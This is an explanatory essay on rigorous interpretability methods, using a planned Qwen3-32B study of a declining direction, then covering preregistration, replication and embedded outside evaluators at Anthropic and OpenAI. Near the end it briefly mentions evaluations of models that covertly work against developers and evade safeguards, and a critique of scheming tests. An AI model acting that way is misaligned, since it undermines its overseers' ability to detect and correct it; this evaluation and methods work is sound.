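The name "Qwen3-32B" doesn't fully identify what the team is studying. An open-weight model's files can change or disappear, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note when and where they downloaded a model and, if the licence allows, keep a copy they can share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with image models, gives the exact revision of every model it uses.

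The team also records the prompt format, numerical precision and sampling procedure. It switches off Qwen3-32B's ability to write out its reasoning before answering, so that a decision to decline usually shows in the first few words. The findings therefore apply only to the model with reasoning switched off. The software always picks the most likely token, which makes runs easier to repeat. Michaelov and colleagues point out that people rarely run models this way, so the team repeats its main test with random sampling.

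The team also records its hardware. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a registered study of a language model, specified the graphics card and driver in advance. It allowed one change before the first replication run and required the researchers to stop if anything changed after that.

### Turning the question into a quantity

"How does the model decide?" is too vague to test. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if somebody could calculate it exactly. The team's claim is that one direction v in the residual stream, at the last token of the prompt, helps determine whether Qwen3-32B declines. Let y = 1 if the reply says that the model doesn't know, and y = 0 otherwise. The estimand is

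effect = p(y = 1 | do(h := h′)) − p(y = 1)

Here h is the residual stream at that point, and h′ is the same stream with only the amount of v changed. If the model normally declines 30% of the questions and declines 65% after the change, the effect is 35 percentage points.

Probe accuracy would be a different estimand, because it measures whether v predicts declining. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau reduces many questions about a network to what it knows and what it uses. The team's claim is about what the network uses, whereas a probe addresses what it knows.

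The team also needs to define "doesn't know", because Qwen3-32B may decline a question it could have answered or make up an answer to one it couldn't. They also ask each question ten times, with random sampling and an instruction to guess, and count the answer as known if at least eight guesses are right. The cut-off of eight is arbitrary, so the team should choose it before seeing the results.

### Drawing the prompts

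Templates like those for the sentences about Mary and John give researchers close control, but it is hard to say what larger group of prompts they represent. The Qwen team instead takes a public collection of real chatbot conversations and lists every English question that asks for one fact about a named person, place or work. The team draws 800 of these 12,000 questions at random, uses 400 to develop its explanation, and keeps the other 400 sealed until the final test.

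Suppose the explanation turns out to hold on 80% of the prompts in a sample. The true share in the population could be higher or lower, and the Wilson interval gives a range for it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true share about 95% of the time.

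| Prompts on which the explanation holds | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

If the explanation succeeds on 16 of 20 prompts, it might still fail on anywhere from fewer than one prompt in ten to two in five. Using 20 times as many prompts makes this confidence interval only about four times narrower, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, n. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a range of 100% to 100% for 20 successes in 20, even though 20 prompts are too few to rule out exceptions.

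The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If 100 people each asked four nearly identical questions, the 400 prompts would contain little more information than 100, and the correct interval would be close to 71% to 87%. The team can avoid this problem by sampling one question per person.

An interval also reflects only the sources of random variation included in its calculation. For some comparisons, *From Plato to Aristotle* used a single draw of 1,024 inputs and calculated intervals by resampling 17 image models, so, as the paper states, the intervals don't account for variation from the draw of inputs. No formula can correct the bias that researchers introduce by picking their clearest cases.

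### Predictions that can fail

The team uses its 400 development prompts to compute v, the average activations for questions the model answers minus the average for those it declines. Activations therefore tend to be higher along v when the model answers. But v might track whether the name is familiar or whether the model has an answer available, and these coincide on most ordinary questions.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The team needs prompts that do the work of the magnet:

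| Prompt | v if it tracks a familiar name | v if it tracks an available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | High | High |
| What did Michael Jordan eat for lunch on 3 May 1991? | High | Low |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Low | Low |
| Michael Batkin plays tennis. Which sport does he play? | Low | High |

A random sample contains few questions about a basketball player's lunch, so the team writes 200 extra prompts similar to the lunch and tennis examples. It reports the results for these prompts separately because they don't represent the population.

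The team then predicts in writing that changing v will reverse the model's decision on at least 40% of the questions it normally answers and at least 40% of those it normally declines. The claim fails if either share is below 20%, or if changing a random direction reverses as many decisions. Anything in between is inconclusive. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds like these because they stop researchers from quietly replacing a claim that misses its threshold with a weaker one.

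Finally, the team preregisters the study by filing the whole plan with a public registry that records the date. The plan includes the rules for grading replies and for excluding prompts, since a researcher who knows the results can easily find a reason to drop an inconvenient case.

### Choosing the controls

To check that v does more than disturb the model, the team repeats the intervention with 20 random directions of the same size. If b of the B random directions have an effect at least as large as v's, the p-value is

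(1 + b) / (1 + B)

If none of 20 random directions matches v, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 directions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The team would need 200 to get below 0.005. The team reports every draw because a single random control can mislead, as one did on Pythia 1B.

The team also shuffles the labels marking which questions the model declined, calculates a new v from the shuffled labels, and runs the intervention again. If the same effect appears, it does not depend on any connection between v and declining.

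Neither control rules out the possibility that v makes the model more or less cautious about everything, not only when it lacks knowledge. The team therefore adds harmful requests, which Qwen3-32B declines for another reason, and requests that need no particular fact, such as one for a short poem. If lowering v made the model refuse to write a poem, v's effect would be much broader than the one the team was looking for.

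### Intervening in both directions

On the sealed prompts, the team lowers v for questions the model normally answers and raises it for questions the model normally declines. In each case, the team sets v to the other group's average from the development prompts, which keeps v within a range the model normally produces.

Suppose Qwen3-32B answers 280 of the 400 questions and declines 120. Lowering v makes it decline 260 of the 280 (93%), and raising v makes it answer 60 of the 120 (50%). The explanation holds for 320 of the 400 prompts (80%), but it is much less reliable for the questions the model originally declined. Something other than a low v must keep the model from answering the remaining 60, perhaps a separate response to questions about very recent events.

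Whether the new answers are correct also matters. When Anthropic activated features for known answers in Haiku, the model made up a claim that Michael Batkin plays chess. If raising v produces similar inventions, v affects whether the model answers but doesn't supply the facts it needs. If the new answers are mostly right, the model already had the facts, and the lower v was preventing it from giving them.

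### Sealed prompts and a second team

The team needs sealed prompts because it had many choices during development. If none of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers were related to declining, testing each at a threshold of 0.05 would still give a 96% chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent, and somewhat less because they aren't. Testing one layer, chosen in advance, on new prompts reduces the chance to 5%.

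A second team should first run the original code on the saved copy of the model, which catches programming errors and hardware effects. It should then write its own code from the registered plan, draw new questions from the same population, and grade the replies without knowing the first team's results.

The teams also have to agree on what would count as a failure to replicate. If the second team finds the explanation holds on 300 of 400 prompts, its result is compatible with the first team's, even though 75% is just outside the first team's interval of 76% to 84%. The second figure also has a margin of error, and the two figures differ by 5 points, give or take about 6.

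The first team reports everything that went wrong. If 40 of the 400 replies were gibberish after the intervention, leaving them out would raise the success rate from 80% to 89%. The report should also list directions that didn't work and predictions that missed their thresholds, so that other teams don't repeat them.

### How registered studies have fared

Psychologists adopted these practices after discovering how unreliable their literature was. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repetitions of 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the repetitions. The reforms that followed included preregistration, larger samples, corrections for multiple tests, and registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

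Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, while only 44% of registered reports did. Some of this gap may exist because psychologists choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. Machine learning researchers have tried the format, for example at a 2020 workshop where reviewers judged proposals before anyone had run the experiments.

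Several recent studies of language models registered predictions on their own initiative. They handled unwelcome results in different ways:

- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), about which rules a model keeps during pretraining, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Of seven results that would have refuted a claim, two occurred.
- *From Plato to Aristotle* reports every failed prediction and describes its measurements without calling them tests.
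- In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers departed once from their plan. Their own rules then required them to call every claim "descriptive only", and they did.
- *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits sharp failures for three of its most useful results. In one, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of activation patching tended to rank them in the wrong order near the end of training.

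These examples suggest that registration makes researchers report failures, although those who register may already be unusually careful. They also show why a study needs to define failure strictly. In one part of *Natural Ungrokking*, the result that would have refuted the claim did not occur, but a timing measure passed its validity check in only one of three runs. The paper acknowledges that the claim has weaker support here than in its other groups.

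The word "preregistered" covers records of very different quality. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for dated files in the researchers' own repository. A digital fingerprint can show that such a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, but outsiders have to trust the researchers about the date. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry, but the researchers had already seen one model's scores on two tests when they registered. They disclosed this, so readers can discount those results. They had also planned for 15 comparisons by requiring each p-value to be below 0.05/15, about 0.0033.

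*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) shows how to combine a pilot with a strict test. The researchers used the pilot to form four hypotheses about how small models learn words, and required the predicted results in all nine training set-ups. They reported exploratory findings separately.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study before the model that will test it exists. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. A prompt that produces this result on one model often fails on another, so a test on the next model is hard to rig. The plan has to define the qualifying releases precisely enough that an outsider could identify them. For the Qwen study, a test on the next model would show whether the mechanism carries over. A failure wouldn't refute the finding about Qwen3-32B.

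Researchers can use hypothesis tests without preregistering a study. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether a circuit meets the requirements for a good one, including that it preserve the model's behaviour and contain nothing superfluous. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The hand-built circuits met the requirements, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

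*Polymorphism Is Rotation* is the registered study closest to an ordinary circuit analysis, and the largest model it examines is a Pythia with 70 million weights. Qwen3-32B is more than 400 times as large, so the practice has not yet been shown to work at that size.

### Remote access to activations

A university group without suitable hardware could still run most of the Qwen study on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. This shared service hosts large open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, which can include reading and changing activations, and the service runs it on its copy of the model and returns the results. The service can't host a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

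Developers could build the same kind of interface for their closed models, though Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed-model interface that lets users even read activations. With one, outsiders could sample their own prompts, choose their own controls and intervene in both directions.

Preregistration could make a more limited arrangement workable. An outside team would register its plan and code, and the developer would run the code on a specified version of the model and release the result of every planned test. The developer would have to reveal only summary figures, but couldn't choose which results to publish. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the developer used the right model, perhaps from an independent observer.

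### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. They have since interpreted the pledge differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

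Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is at the highest level.

Reuters reports that model architecture is off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from publications. The difference matters for studying activations because a team that can see the architecture can design its own patching experiment, even if it can't publish the details. Without that access, the team has to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell it what to patch.

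OpenAI took another month, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table uses terms that Zvi quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
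| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | Access to saved versions of the model and training records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

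ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. This access could be enough for a serious study of a closed model's internals. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but mainly to assess abilities and risks.

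Critics think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms with METR's proposal from October, under which outside experimenters would ideally have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would use.

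The Goodfire arrangement matters most for studies of mechanisms because it is the only one of the four whose stated purpose is to analyse model internals. It is also the least independent check. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, and Zvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Its findings could still be valuable, particularly if Goodfire registered some predictions and published the ones that failed.

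### Cost, secrecy and discovery

A strict design needs only modest computation when the model already exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several null controls take a single run of the model or less, and that researchers can reuse saved activations to calculate uncertainty. The main Qwen test needs 22 replies to each of 400 prompts: one normal, one with v changed and 20 with random directions. A few graphics processors could produce these 8,800 short replies quickly.

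People's time costs more. Grading 8,800 replies by hand at one minute each would take about 147 hours, so the team would probably grade them with a language model and check a random sample by hand. Understanding 400 attribution graphs would take even longer, 400 to 800 hours at one to two hours each. The team could instead trace 20 random prompts, form an explanation from those graphs, and test the explanation's predictions on 400 other prompts with a simple intervention.

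Security is a more serious obstacle to outside access. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final output table of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public interface. Access to activations would probably reveal more. The companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

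These risks justify secure rooms, limits on copying and some redactions, but not strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Both companies were still seeking such control on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, though Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Commercial ties are a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for evaluation work by Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

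The best objection to strict designs is that they work better for confirming ideas than for finding them. Anthropic's researchers could not have preregistered the prediction that Haiku plans its rhymes, because they expected it to improvise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts exploratory work from its recommendations.

But exploratory results cause trouble when people treat them as confirmed. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly misbehave. The institute complained that many of these tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and compared them to research from the 1970s in which excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Researchers who run such tests reply that a shocking example can reveal a real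 danger even if it doesn't show how often the danger occurs.

Both sides have a point, and the Qwen design allows both kinds of work. The team can explore its 400 development prompts however it likes, following up odd results and changing its mind along the way. The strict rules apply only when it opens the other 400.
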